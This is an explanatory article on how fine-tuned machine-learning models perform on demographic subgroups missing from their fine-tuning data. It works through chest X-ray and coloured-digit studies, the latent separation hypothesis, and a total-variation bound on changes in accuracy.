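# How fine-tuned models perform on demographic subgroups missing from their fine-tuning data

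## What it means for a subgroup to be unseen

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already had a much broader first round of training. Developers use it because good data for a particular job are usually scarce. A hospital may have a few thousand X-rays with reliable diagnoses, which is too few to build a model from scratch but enough to adapt an existing one. Small datasets like this have gaps, and sometimes they leave out a whole group of people to whom the model is later applied. Clinical trials, for example, often exclude pregnant women for safety reasons, as Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues point out in *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022).

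A subgroup is the part of a dataset that shares a value of some attribute, such as women, speakers with one accent, or X-rays taken from the side. An unseen subgroup has no examples in the fine-tuning data, and zero-shot transfer is a model's performance on such a subgroup. Some models do as well on an unseen subgroup as they would have if the fine-tuning data had included it, and others fail badly. A subgroup's absence alone is therefore not enough to predict how well a model will do on it.

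### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Suppose a hospital needs a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs in a chest X-ray. It fine-tunes an existing image model on X-rays of men only, and then uses the model on women.

The existing model has already been pretrained, which might have been on a million everyday photographs or a large archive of scans. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An image passes through a stack of layers, and the second-to-last layer produces a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called the image's representation. The last layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that there is fluid.

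In last-layer fine-tuning, the hospital retrains only the final layer's weights. Every X-ray keeps the representation that the pretrained model gives it, and the men's images determine only how much each number in that representation counts toward the prediction. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so training on men can also shift the representations of women's X-rays. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) can shift them too, although it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the correction could be the product of a 1,000-by-8 grid and an 8-by-1,000 grid, so the hospital would train 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

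Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran a real version of this experiment in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They fully fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to recognise 14 chest diseases, once on men only and once on women only. They evaluated the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Over 20 random splits of the data, models trained on men did consistently worse on women than models trained on women did, and the reverse held for men.

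A subgroup is unseen when its allocation, meaning its share of a fixed-size fine-tuning set, is 0%. In a set of 20,000 X-rays, a 30% allocation to women means 6,000 images of women and 14,000 of men, and adding an image of a woman means removing one of a man. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models at eleven allocations from 0 to 100% and fitted a straight line to each subgroup's performance against its allocation. The slope measures allocation sensitivity, or how much performance on a subgroup changes as its allocation changes. If the line for women is flat, a model fine-tuned on no women performs as well on women as one fine-tuned only on women.

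### Four kinds of absence

Researchers study several kinds of absence under much the same name, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

In most of the experiments by Alloula and colleagues, women were missing from the fine-tuning data but present in the pretraining data. The team first trained their chest X-ray model on a random sample of 33,237 images from the same archive they later used for fine-tuning. Roughly half the patients in that archive are women, so the model had already learned its representations partly from women's X-rays. When the team then retrained only the last layer, fine-tuning on men could change only how that layer used those representations.

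Women's X-rays may also be missing from both pretraining and fine-tuning. That was probably the case in the study by Larrazabal and colleagues, since ImageNet contains photographs of women but presumably no X-rays of their chests. Developers pretrain large language models on much of the public web, so it is hard to be sure that any group is missing from both stages.

A different problem arises when a group is missing for one label only. Imagine that the fine-tuning set does include women, but that all of them are healthy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, give a formula that helps to show what goes wrong. They split the probability of a diagnosis into three factors: one for the features that bear on it (the look of the lungs), one for the attribute (sex) and one for how common the diagnosis is. The factor for sex is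 a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{fluid, look of the lungs})}{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{look of the lungs})}$$

If no woman in the data has fluid, the numerator of the ratio is zero. A model that fits these data closely will then give women a probability near zero, at least when their lungs look like those of healthy women in the data. If the data contain no women at all, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined. The fine-tuning data then don't determine how the model classifies a woman's X-ray, which depends instead on pretraining and the fine-tuning method. Yang and colleagues call this case "attribute generalization".

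Leaving one sex out of only one diagnosis can do damage that leaving it out entirely does not, because the model can learn to use sex as a clue to the diagnosis. Kehrenberg and colleagues showed the same effect with colour. When they trained ordinary classifiers on green and purple handwritten 2s and 4s but left out the purple 4s, the classifiers did no better than chance on purple digits. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical case, in which models diagnosed narrowed leg arteries from images of the calf. In the most extreme training set, all the diseased people were men and all the healthy people were women. The model trained on it had an AUC 0.21 lower on balanced test data than on test data with the same skew. The study had only 147 participants, 48 of them in each training set, so the exact size of the drop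 is uncertain.

Finally, fine-tuning data can include members of a group without naming the group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used LoRA to fine-tune language models to predict how groups of Americans answer opinion polls. Their training prompts named 22 groups, such as people living in the South, but no age groups. They then tested the models on groups such as people aged 18 to 29. But the training figures for the South presumably included answers from Southerners of that age. The hospital would be in the same position if its X-rays were sorted by ward and included many women, but had no record of which patients were women. Accurate predictions for the unnamed age groups are therefore weaker evidence about how models perform on people missing from the data than success in the original X-ray example would be.

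### Three measures of success

The hospital can judge its men-only model by its accuracy on women, or by the gap between its accuracy on women and on men. It can also train a second model on a set of the same size that does include women, and compare how well the two models do on women. The difference between them is the cost of absence. The three measures can disagree, as these invented figures for three diagnoses show:

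| Diagnosis | Men-only model, tested on women | Men-only model, tested on men | Model trained with women, tested on women | Gap between groups | Cost of absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 88% | 88% | 95% | 0 points | 7 points |
| Pneumonia | 76% | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 0 points |
| Enlarged heart | 94% | 99% | 95% | 5 points | 1 point |

An auditor who compared women with men would pass the model for fluid, although leaving women out of the fine-tuning data lowers its score on them by seven points. The auditor would object to the pneumonia model and might ask for more X-rays of women, but these would not help. Something else makes pneumonia harder to detect in women here, perhaps poorer images or less reliable diagnoses in the records. The model for an enlarged heart is the most accurate of the three on women but still shows a gap between the sexes, almost none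 of which comes from leaving women out.

Isolating the effect of a subgroup's absence requires comparing models trained with and without that subgroup on the same test data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark paper covering ten datasets where the data in use differ from the training data, illustrates this with wheat. A model trained to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields may do worse on North American ones, but part of the drop may occur because wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder for any model. *WILDS* therefore keeps the test images fixed and replaces some of the training images with images from the test regions, so that the training set stays about the same size. Accuracy on the test regions was 63.3% with the replacement images and 49.6% without them, so absence accounted for nearly 14 points.

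Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) provide a real counterpart to the pneumonia row in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They trained X-ray models on sets with 0, 50 and 100% women. For collapsed lungs in one of their two datasets, the models did better on men at every setting, even when all the training images came from women. In the other dataset, the models did better on women. A gap between the sexes is therefore poor evidence that one of them was missing from training.

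The measured loss in performance from leaving a subgroup out depends somewhat on the model chosen for comparison. Alloula and colleagues compare a 0% allocation with a 100% allocation, while *WILDS* uses mixed training sets for four of its ten datasets, including the wheat images. A mixed set could understate the loss because a single model then has to fit both groups. The choice may matter little for chest X-rays, since Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference, for either sex, between training on a balanced set and training on that sex alone. They also gave the male and female sets the same number of images per disease, so that differences in disease prevalence would not be mistaken for an effect of sex.

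A model may still not be good enough to use on a subgroup even if leaving that subgroup out of the fine-tuning data lowers its performance there only slightly. For a woman with suspected pneumonia, the relevant figure is the 76%.

### Does more data from a group help that group?

The usual assumption is that it does. It lies behind the standard advice to collect more data from people whom a dataset underrepresents, or to rebalance the data already in hand. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, turned the assumption into a formula for a model's error on a group $g$:

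$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{p_g}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{q_g}} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the total number from all groups. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own data can reduce. Its size depends on $\sigma_g$, and $p_g$ determines how fast it shrinks as $n_g$ grows. If $p_g = 0.5$, for example, quadrupling the number of women in the training data halves the term. Data from any group reduces the second term in the same way, with $\tau_g$ affecting its size and $q_g$ determining how fast it shrinks. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error that remains however much data the hospital collects.

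If the hospital trained separate models for men and women, men's X-rays would not improve the model for women, and $\tau_g$ would be zero. If sex made no difference to the task and the model reflected that, $\sigma_g$ would be zero and only the total number of X-rays would matter. Most tasks should fall between these extremes. Rolf and colleagues work through a simple example, a linear model in which two groups share every coefficient except a constant that differs between them. Data from both groups help to estimate the shared coefficients, but only a group's own data can help to estimate its constant.

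The formula can also help guide data collection. Suppose there are two groups that differ only in how common they are, and $p_g$ is 1 for both. To minimise error over the whole population, a group that makes up a tenth of the population should get a quarter of the training set.

The formula does not apply to unseen subgroups. As $n_g$ falls towards zero, its first term grows without bound, so the predicted error for a group with no examples is infinite. This is wrong for a model that can draw on pretraining and on other groups. Rolf and colleagues assume the formula holds only above a minimum group size, which they set between 50 and 2,500 examples in their five datasets.

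The formula can also fail within that range. It implies that extra data never hurt, but in a collection of skin images, Rolf and colleagues raised the AUC on the remaining images from 0.890 to 0.905 by removing one large source from the training set. Alloula and colleagues use straight lines because fitting the formula to their chest X-ray models gave unstable results. For one sex, the estimate of $\tau_g$ was about 3,137, with a standard deviation of nearly 14,000. They attribute this partly to subgroups whose performance did not improve at all as their allocation rose, which leaves no curve to fit.

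The usual assumption cannot explain those flat lines. Alloula and colleagues propose an explanation based on latent separation, which is how different the representations of two subgroups are among examples with the same correct label. They compare examples with the same label because men in their X-ray archive have fluid around the lungs somewhat more often than women, so a difference in disease would otherwise look like a difference in sex. They measure separation mainly by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and they use it both to derive a bound on changes in accuracy and to analyse experiments that begin with coloured digits. Their latent separation hypothesis is that the further apart two subgroups lie in the pretrained model's representations, the more a fine-tuned model's performance on each depends on that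 subgroup's allocation. If men and women with the same diagnosis have nearly the same representations, fine-tuning on men alone should reduce performance on women only slightly, but if their representations are far apart, the reduction should be large.

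## New colours and new digits

Groups of patients differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference explains a result. Handwritten digits are simpler because a researcher can choose how the groups differ. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) therefore started with digits in *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, the retitled latest version of the paper that proposed the latent separation hypothesis. They used a version of MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with half the digits coloured red and half green, and trained a network to label each digit odd or even.

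Each image belongs to one subgroup by colour and to another by value (below or above 5). Colour doesn't affect whether a digit is odd, so a good network should give red and green digits similar representations. It can't discard the digit's shape, because the shape determines the answer. The hypothesis therefore predicts that fine-tuning on red digits alone will barely affect accuracy on green ones, while fine-tuning on low digits alone will reduce accuracy on high ones.

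### Eleven training sets and nine runs

The team used the same design for the digits as for their later experiments on X-rays, skin images and online comments. They first trained a model on a random sample of the data. For the digits, this was a small two-layer image network trained from scratch on 5,000 images. They then retrained its last layer on eleven fine-tuning sets, in which one subgroup's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Each set had 24,000 digits, and the team tested the models on another 4,000.

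All eleven sets have to be the same size, since otherwise a model could improve just by having more images. At 100% allocation, every image comes from a single subgroup, so the smallest subgroup limits the size of all the sets. The team therefore left some of the available data unused.

To reduce the role of luck, they pretrained three networks from different random starting points and fine-tuned each on three random draws of the data. That makes nine models at every allocation, or 99 for each pair of subgroups. The repeats matter most for the real datasets, where the effect of allocation is often smaller than one percentage point. As a control, they also divided each dataset into two random groups, for which allocation should make no difference.

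They summarised the results by the slope of the fitted line, averaged over the two subgroups, and by the cost of absence. The slope is less noisy because it uses all eleven sets, but it can understate how steep the change is near the ends of the line. On the three real datasets, Alloula and colleagues found slopes about twice as steep, on average, when they used only allocations of 0 to 10% and 90 to 100%. Going from no examples of a subgroup to a few may therefore help more than the overall slope suggests.

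### An absent colour and absent digits

The results matched the prediction. Accuracy on red and green digits stayed roughly the same whatever their share of the fine-tuning set, even when it was zero. Accuracy on the low and high digits fell sharply as their share fell.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a representation consists of only two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and that the digits have these positions regardless of colour:

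| Digits | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Odd, below 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Even, below 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Odd, above 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Even, above 5 | 0 | −1 |

The last layer computes a score, $w_1u + w_2v$, and labels a digit odd if the score is positive. Fine-tuning on red digits of every value makes both weights positive. Green digits have the same positions as red ones, so the model labels them correctly too. But if the fine-tuning set contains only digits below 5, $v$ is zero in every image and the data don't constrain $w_2$. If $w_2$ is negative, the model will get every digit above 5 wrong. Two positive weights would classify all the digits correctly using the same representation, so the failure comes from the fine-tuning data.

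In the real network, the low and high digits overlapped much more than they do in this example. Measuring the overlap takes some care, because total variation distance is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. Alloula and colleagues first compress each representation into a shorter list that keeps at least 70% of the variation between images. They then take one number at a time, divide its range into 50 bins and calculate

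$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_b |p(b) - q(b)|$$

where $p(b)$ and $q(b)$ are the shares of the two subgroups' images that fall in bin $b$. With three bins instead of 50, for instance, red odd digits might have shares of 50, 30 and 20%, and green odd digits 45, 30 and 25%. The differences are 5, 0 and 5 points, and half their sum gives a TV of 0.05. The team does this separately for odd and even digits and averages the results over all the numbers in the list.

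The average TV between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the value between red and green digits. The real contrast is larger, because two random samples from the same distribution fill the 50 bins in slightly different proportions, which puts the estimate above zero even for groups that don't differ. The value for colour was close to the value for random groups, so the team found almost no separation by colour. The random component depends on the amount of data. In the much smaller skin dataset, even random groups had a TV above 0.25, so a TV of 0.17 is informative only when compared with random groups from the same dataset.

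Three other common explanations for allocation sensitivity fail here because they predict that colour and digit value would behave alike. Each colour and each range of digits made up half of the pretraining data, so neither colour and neither range needed more fine-tuning data because of rarity in pretraining. The pretrained model was equally accurate on every group, which rules out poor initial performance as the reason. Half the digits in every group were odd, so changing the allocation did not change the proportion of odd digits in the fine-tuning set.

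Low and high digits differ both in their representations and in the feature that determines the label, while digits of different colours differ in neither. Real data are therefore needed to test whether separation in the representation would matter for an attribute that is visible there but irrelevant to the task, as a patient's sex might be in a general-purpose X-ray model.

The network had also seen the new colours and digits before fine-tuning. The 5,000 images in the first round of training included both colours and all the digits, correctly labelled, so the network could already have learned that red and green odd digits belong together. Likewise, the drop in accuracy on high digits occurred in a network that had previously learned to classify them. Alloula and colleagues describe the colour result as zero-shot generalisation to new colours, but it doesn't show how the network would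 handle a blue digit. A network trained only on red digits might respond only to an image's red channel, where a pure green digit would be invisible.

### When colour becomes a clue

Transfer to a colour can also fail when the colour appears with only one of the labels, as in Kehrenberg and colleagues' experiment with green and purple 2s and 4s. They kept all the purple 2s, 30% of the green 2s and all the green 4s, but removed every purple 4. During training they drew equal numbers of 2s and 4s, and equal numbers of purple and green 2s, so about 25% of the digits were purple 2s, 25% were green 2s and 50% were green 4s.

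At least three rules would do well on these data. The table shows how accurate each would be if it were applied perfectly, with test digits that are half 2s and half 4s in each colour:

| Rule | Training digits | Green test digits | Purple test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple means 2, green means 4 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Purple means 2, use shape for green | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Use shape for every digit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

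The last two rules are equally accurate on the training digits, so training accuracy doesn't favour the one that works for purple 4s. Either of the rules involving colour would explain why ordinary training did no better than chance on purple digits. Over 30 repeats, three training methods designed to protect weak subgroups did no better. Some of these methods give more weight to the examples or groups that a model gets wrong, but the training data contained no purple 4s.

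The remedy that Kehrenberg and colleagues propose uses a second set of images with no labels for either digit or colour. This set must include the missing combination. A hospital could use it in a similar situation if it had plenty of X-rays of women with fluid around the lungs but no diagnoses attached to them. The method has several steps:

1. A clustering program sorts the unlabelled digits into four clusters, which should correspond to the four combinations of digit and colour.
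2. The method draws small batches from the unlabelled set, with equal numbers from each cluster, and matching batches from the labelled set, with extra green 4s in place of the missing purple ones.
3. A second network, the discriminator, receives the representations of a whole batch and learns to tell which set it came from. As long as colour is visible in the representations, the lack of purple 4s gives the labelled batches away.
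4. The main network learns to produce representations that defeat the discriminator. It must also keep the information needed to predict the digit, so the way to succeed is to remove the colour.

With this method, accuracy on the weaker colour was around 95% even in the worst runs. The clustering was about 96% accurate on average. The method usually worked well without the clustering step too, although in one run without it, the method did no better than ordinary training.

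The team also removed purple from the labelled data altogether, which brings the experiment closer to the case of an unseen subgroup. Although colour was then no longer a clue to the label, the remedy became less reliable. Its typical accuracy remained high and well above that of ordinary training, but some runs failed badly because the labelled data no longer showed which purple digits belong with which green ones. The network can defeat the discriminator by grouping purple 4s with green 4s, as intended, or with green 2s. To get the intended grouping, the team could rely only on the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions. Images reconstructed from the representations suggest that the worst runs learned the wrong grouping.

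This doesn't conflict with the success on absent colours in Alloula and colleagues' experiment. Their network had labelled examples of both colours in its first round of training, and those labels determine which red and green digits belong to the same class. The classifiers in the green and purple experiment had labelled examples of green digits only.

Kehrenberg and colleagues repeated the one-label experiment on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. The task was to detect smiling, and they removed one combination of sex and expression at a time, such as smiling women. Versions of their method matched or beat the alternatives that had no extra labels, but clustering often made the results worse. Clustering correctly identified only about 60% of the photographs in the missing combination, whereas drawing photographs at random already gave reasonably balanced batches.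 The remedy therefore depends on how easily the missing group can be picked out without labels, which may be much harder for real groups of people than for purple digits.

### Unseen kinds of animals and objects

Photographs of animals and objects offer a harder version of the test with low and high digits. ImageNet labels a dog by its breed. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) merged such labels into broader categories, then put half the kinds in each category into the training data and kept the other half for testing. In its Living-17 benchmark, the training dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese, the test dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons, and the correct answer for all of them is "dog". The team trained its networks only on the seen kinds, so the unseen kinds were missing from all of training, not just from fine-tuning.

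They report these accuracies for ResNet-50, a widely used image network:

| Benchmark | Seen kinds | Unseen kinds | Unseen kinds, after retraining the last layer on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

The number in each name is the number of categories, so random guessing would score below 8% on all four benchmarks. The networks therefore transfer much of what they learn about some subgroups, such as bloodhounds, to others, such as papillons, but their accuracy still falls by 29 to 46 points.

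Retraining only the last layer on the unseen kinds recovered between 58 and 81% of the lost accuracy (last column). Much of the information needed to recognise a papillon as a dog must therefore have been in the representation already, as in the invented example with $u$ and $v$, but the last layer had not learned to use it. Networks trained from the start on the test kinds did better than those with only a new last layer, so the representation was also imperfect.

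The unseen kinds are unlikely to be harder to recognise in themselves, because the division into seen and unseen kinds was random. A comparison with people also supports this. Santurkar and colleagues showed paid annotators photographs from two unnamed categories and asked them to sort new photographs into the two groups. The annotators were only slightly less accurate on unseen kinds than on seen ones, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way task, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on seen kinds but less accurate on unseen ones.

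The team then varied how closely the unseen kinds resembled the seen ones. They used a tree of categories that they had adapted by hand from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so that things that look alike sit close together. In an easy division, the unseen kinds were close to the seen kinds in the tree, and in a hard division they were far from them. Accuracy on the seen kinds was about the same in both divisions, but accuracy on the unseen kinds was considerably lower in the hard one. After the team retrained the last layer on the unseen kinds, this difference largely disappeared.

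This result is expected under the latent separation hypothesis, which was proposed five years after the study. The support is indirect because distance in a tree of categories is only a proxy for distance between representations. The study also concerns kinds missing from all of training, which goes beyond the setting Alloula and colleagues had in mind.

The team tried adding noise to the training images, erasing random patches and using images altered to mislead the network. None of these changes raised the share of accuracy that networks kept on unseen kinds by more than a few percentage points. On Living-17, for example, erasing patches raised a smaller network's accuracy on unseen kinds from 58.2% to 59.6%, which is within the margin of error.

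### Rebalancing cannot supply missing examples

Yang and colleagues use Living-17, ImageNetBG and NICO++ to study attributes missing from training. In ImageNetBG, the test photographs have different backgrounds from the training photographs. NICO++ has 60 categories of objects in six types of surroundings, and some combinations, such as a particular animal in autumn, may be missing from the training set.

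With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where a model is least accurate, was 76.8% on ImageNetBG, 35.0% on NICO++ and 27.7% on Living-17. The Living-17 figure is much lower than the 58.2% in the table above partly because it covers only the hardest category, while 58.2% is an average over all 17. The high score on ImageNetBG fits the pattern in the digits, since the background, like colour, is irrelevant to what the object is. But the datasets have different numbers of groups and categories, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

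Yang and colleagues also tested whether rebalancing the training data helps when a subgroup is missing. They rebalanced it either while the network learned its representations or while it learned the final classifier. When the data contained a misleading clue, such as a background that usually goes with one label, rebalancing for the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average. When some labels were much rarer than others, the gain was 11.9 points. For missing attributes, rebalancing at either stage lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Rebalancing changes how much each example counts, and a missing group has no examples to reweight.

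More recent work has improved on these scores. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, leave a trained network's representations alone and replace its last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each of these has one "prototype" per category, a learned point in the space of representations, and favours the category whose prototype is closest to the image. A penalty during training pushes the 15 prototypes for a category apart so that they pick up different features, and the method averages the 15 predictions. The team tested it on networks with ordinary training and on networks that had trained for longer on more varied versions of the images. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

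| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ordinary training plus prototypes | Longer training | Longer training plus prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 76.8% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| NICO++ | 35.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Living-17 | 48.0% | 54.0% | 53.3% | 63.0% |

On ImageNetBG, most of the improvement came from longer training alone. The gain on Living-17 is more interesting because the prototypes added nearly ten points to the longer-trained network without changing its representations. That agrees with the evidence from *BREEDS* that much of the loss on unseen kinds arises in the last layer. However, To and colleagues trained the prototypes on validation images that the original network had not used for training, and this extra data could explain some of the gain. Their total improvement on Living-17 was also from 48.0% to 63.0%, not from the 27.7% that Yang and colleagues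 report for ordinary training.

The jump on NICO++ deserves less weight. Several methods score exactly 25.0, 33.3 or 50.0% on it, with no variation between repeated runs, so the worst group probably contains only a handful of test photographs. If so, one or two more correct answers could account for the whole improvement. NICO++ also differs from the other two datasets in what is missing. If the training set has cats and autumn scenes but no cats in autumn, autumn can become evidence against "cat", just as purple became evidence against 4.

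## What similar representations guarantee

In the digit experiments, leaving a colour out of the fine-tuning set did almost no harm, and red and green digits had nearly the same representations. Alloula and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this pattern. If two subgroups have similar representations for each label, retraining the last layer on a different mix of them can change accuracy on either subgroup only slightly, unless overall accuracy changes too. The theorem expresses similarity in terms of total variation distance (TV), which is hard to measure.

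### Total variation distance as a gap in accuracy

Imagine that the hospital takes one number from the representation of each X-ray that shows fluid, and sorts the X-rays into three bins:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with fluid | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Women with fluid | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Difference | −20 points | +10 points | +10 points |

Half the sum of the absolute differences gives a TV of 0.20. TV is also the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. Here that event is "middle or high", which covers 90% of the men and 70% of the women. The two calculations agree because the event with the largest gap consists of all the bins where men have the higher share.

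A last layer that diagnosed fluid in the middle and high bins would detect 90% of the men's cases but only 70% of the women's. That 20-point gap is the largest that any rule based on these bins could produce. For any label, a classifier's accuracy can therefore differ between two groups by at most the TV between their cases with that label.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares two last layers, such as one trained on men and one trained on women, that share a fixed representation. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on X-rays with fluid and its accuracy on X-rays without it. This prevents a model from scoring well just by never diagnosing fluid.

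Let $\varepsilon$ be a number at least as large as the TV between men's and women's representations, both among test patients with fluid and among those without it. Then

$$|\text{Acc}'_{\text{women}} - \text{Acc}''_{\text{women}}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

where one and two dashes mark the two models, and accuracies without a subscript cover all test patients. The proof takes five steps:

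1. Take the patients with fluid, and let $\pi$ be the share of them who are women. The distribution of representations for the whole set is a mixture, $P_{\text{all}} = \pi P_{\text{women}} + (1-\pi)P_{\text{men}}$. It follows that $P_{\text{women}} - P_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)(P_{\text{women}} - P_{\text{men}})$. The TV between women and everyone is thus $(1-\pi)$ times the TV between women and men, which is at most $\varepsilon$.
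2. The first model diagnoses fluid whenever a representation falls in a certain region. Its accuracy on women with fluid is the probability that their representations fall there. By the definition of TV, this probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the same probability for everyone with fluid.
3. The same reasoning applies to patients without fluid. Averaging over the two labels, the first model's accuracy on women is within $\varepsilon$ of its accuracy on everyone.
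4. The second model's accuracy on women is likewise within $\varepsilon$ of its own accuracy on everyone.
5. Getting from the first model's accuracy on women to the second model's therefore takes a change of at most $\varepsilon$, then the difference in overall accuracy, then another change of at most $\varepsilon$. Together these make up the right-hand side.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the models have equal overall accuracy, their accuracy on women can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.17, the limit is 34 points. The first version of the theorem had $4\varepsilon$ instead of $2\varepsilon$, which would double these limits to 20 and 68 points. A difference in overall accuracy usually adds little to the limit, since the standard deviation of overall accuracy across allocations was 0.016 for the digits and 0.002 or less for the three real datasets.

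These limits are loose. The estimated TV between red and green digits is about half the 0.17 for low and high digits. That would allow accuracy to change by about 17 points, but accuracy on red and green digits barely changed. Step 1 tightens the limit modestly. When women make up half of the test patients with each label, $(1-\pi)$ is one half, so the limit falls from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

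The proof does not depend on how the hospital trained the two last layers, so the theorem also covers a fine-tuning set in which all the women are healthy. A last layer can hardly use sex to predict the diagnosis if the representations of men and women with the same diagnosis are almost identical.

The limit is harder to apply to full fine-tuning, which changes the representation. Steps 1 to 4 treat each model separately, so the limit still holds if $\varepsilon$ is large enough for both models' representations after training. Measuring only the pretrained model can't establish whether it is. Alloula and colleagues note that the theorem would even apply to raw images, but the TV between groups of raw images is often so large that the limit is useless.

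### Little change is not the same as good performance

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy on women because both are bad. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, a model that gives every input the same representation. The TV between the representations of men and women is then zero. Any last layer gives every patient the same answer, so balanced accuracy is 50% for both sexes, whether or not the fine-tuning data includes women.

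The proof does give a minimum accuracy on women if the hospital also knows the model's accuracy on men. Comparing women directly with men in steps 2 and 3 shows that any single model's accuracy on women is within $\varepsilon$ of its accuracy on men. A men-only model with 90% balanced accuracy on men would have at least 85% on women if $\varepsilon$ were 0.05.

When TV is large, the theorem rules out almost no outcomes. In an invented example, the representation has two numbers. The first, $u$, is 1 for patients with fluid and −1 for patients without it. The second, $v$, is 0 for men and 10 for women. Men and women with the same diagnosis never have the same representation, so the TV between them is 1, the maximum. The last layer computes $w_1u + w_2v$ and diagnoses fluid if the result is positive.

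Since $v$ is zero for every man, fine-tuning on men makes $w_1$ positive but provides no information about $w_2$. If $w_2$ starts at zero, ordinary training leaves it there, and the model diagnoses every woman correctly. If $w_2$ starts at 0.5 and $w_1$ ends up at 1, the model gives women with fluid a score of 6 and women without it a score of 4. It then diagnoses fluid in every woman, so its balanced accuracy on them is 50%. The representation and the TV are the same in both cases.

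The theorem therefore supports only half of the latent separation hypothesis, that subgroups with similar representations should have low allocation sensitivity. The claim that sensitivity rises with separation rests on experiments, including some in which Alloula and colleagues made the groups' representations more similar.

### Measuring the distance

To calculate $\varepsilon$, the hospital needs X-rays of women with known diagnoses, which its fine-tuning set lacks. If it had X-rays of 100 women with fluid and 100 without, it could test the men-only model on them directly. If the model's true accuracy were 90% on both groups, the measured accuracy would usually be within about four points of that. A TV estimate from the same X-rays would be much less reliable.

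Measuring TV is more useful before the hospital collects a large fine-tuning set. With a single labelled sample, the hospital can rank many attributes by how much they separate patients in the pretrained model's representations. Alloula and colleagues suggest using such a ranking to decide which subgroups to balance. For this purpose, the measured distances need only be accurate enough to rank the attributes correctly.

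The upward bias of their histogram method can be large in small samples. When $n$ images from each group spread evenly over 50 bins, the average estimate for identical groups is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{50}{\pi n}}$$

This comes to about 0.4 for 100 images per group, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000. The skin dataset had only 1,000 test images, 175 of them malignant. Splitting those 175 evenly between two groups leaves fewer than two per bin in each. The estimates for that dataset were so high that the calculated limits on the change in accuracy were all above 50 points.

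Comparing each estimate with the value for a random split is a sensible check, but the random groups should be the same size as the real ones. Alloula and colleagues used random groups that were roughly equal halves, whereas only about 3% of the online comments in their collection mention sexual orientation. The estimate for that small group will be noisier than the estimate for two random halves, so part of the group's apparent separation may be due to its size.

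Other parts of the method push the estimate down. The team compresses the representation before measuring it, which removes any difference between the groups in the discarded part. The 50 bins hide differences within each bin. Averaging over the numbers in the compressed list can hide much more. If one of 100 numbers completely separates men from women and the other 99 have the same distribution for both, the average TV is 0.01, but the theorem requires the TV between the joint distributions of all 100 numbers, which is 1.

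Groups can even differ when every number has the same distribution in both. In this invented example, the four combinations are the only ones that occur among patients with fluid:

| First number | Second number | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

Each number is 0 for half the men and half the women, so the TV for each number alone is 0. But no man has the same pair of numbers as any woman, so the joint TV is 1. A last layer that added the two numbers and predicted fluid when the sum was above 1.5 would detect half the men's cases and none of the women's.

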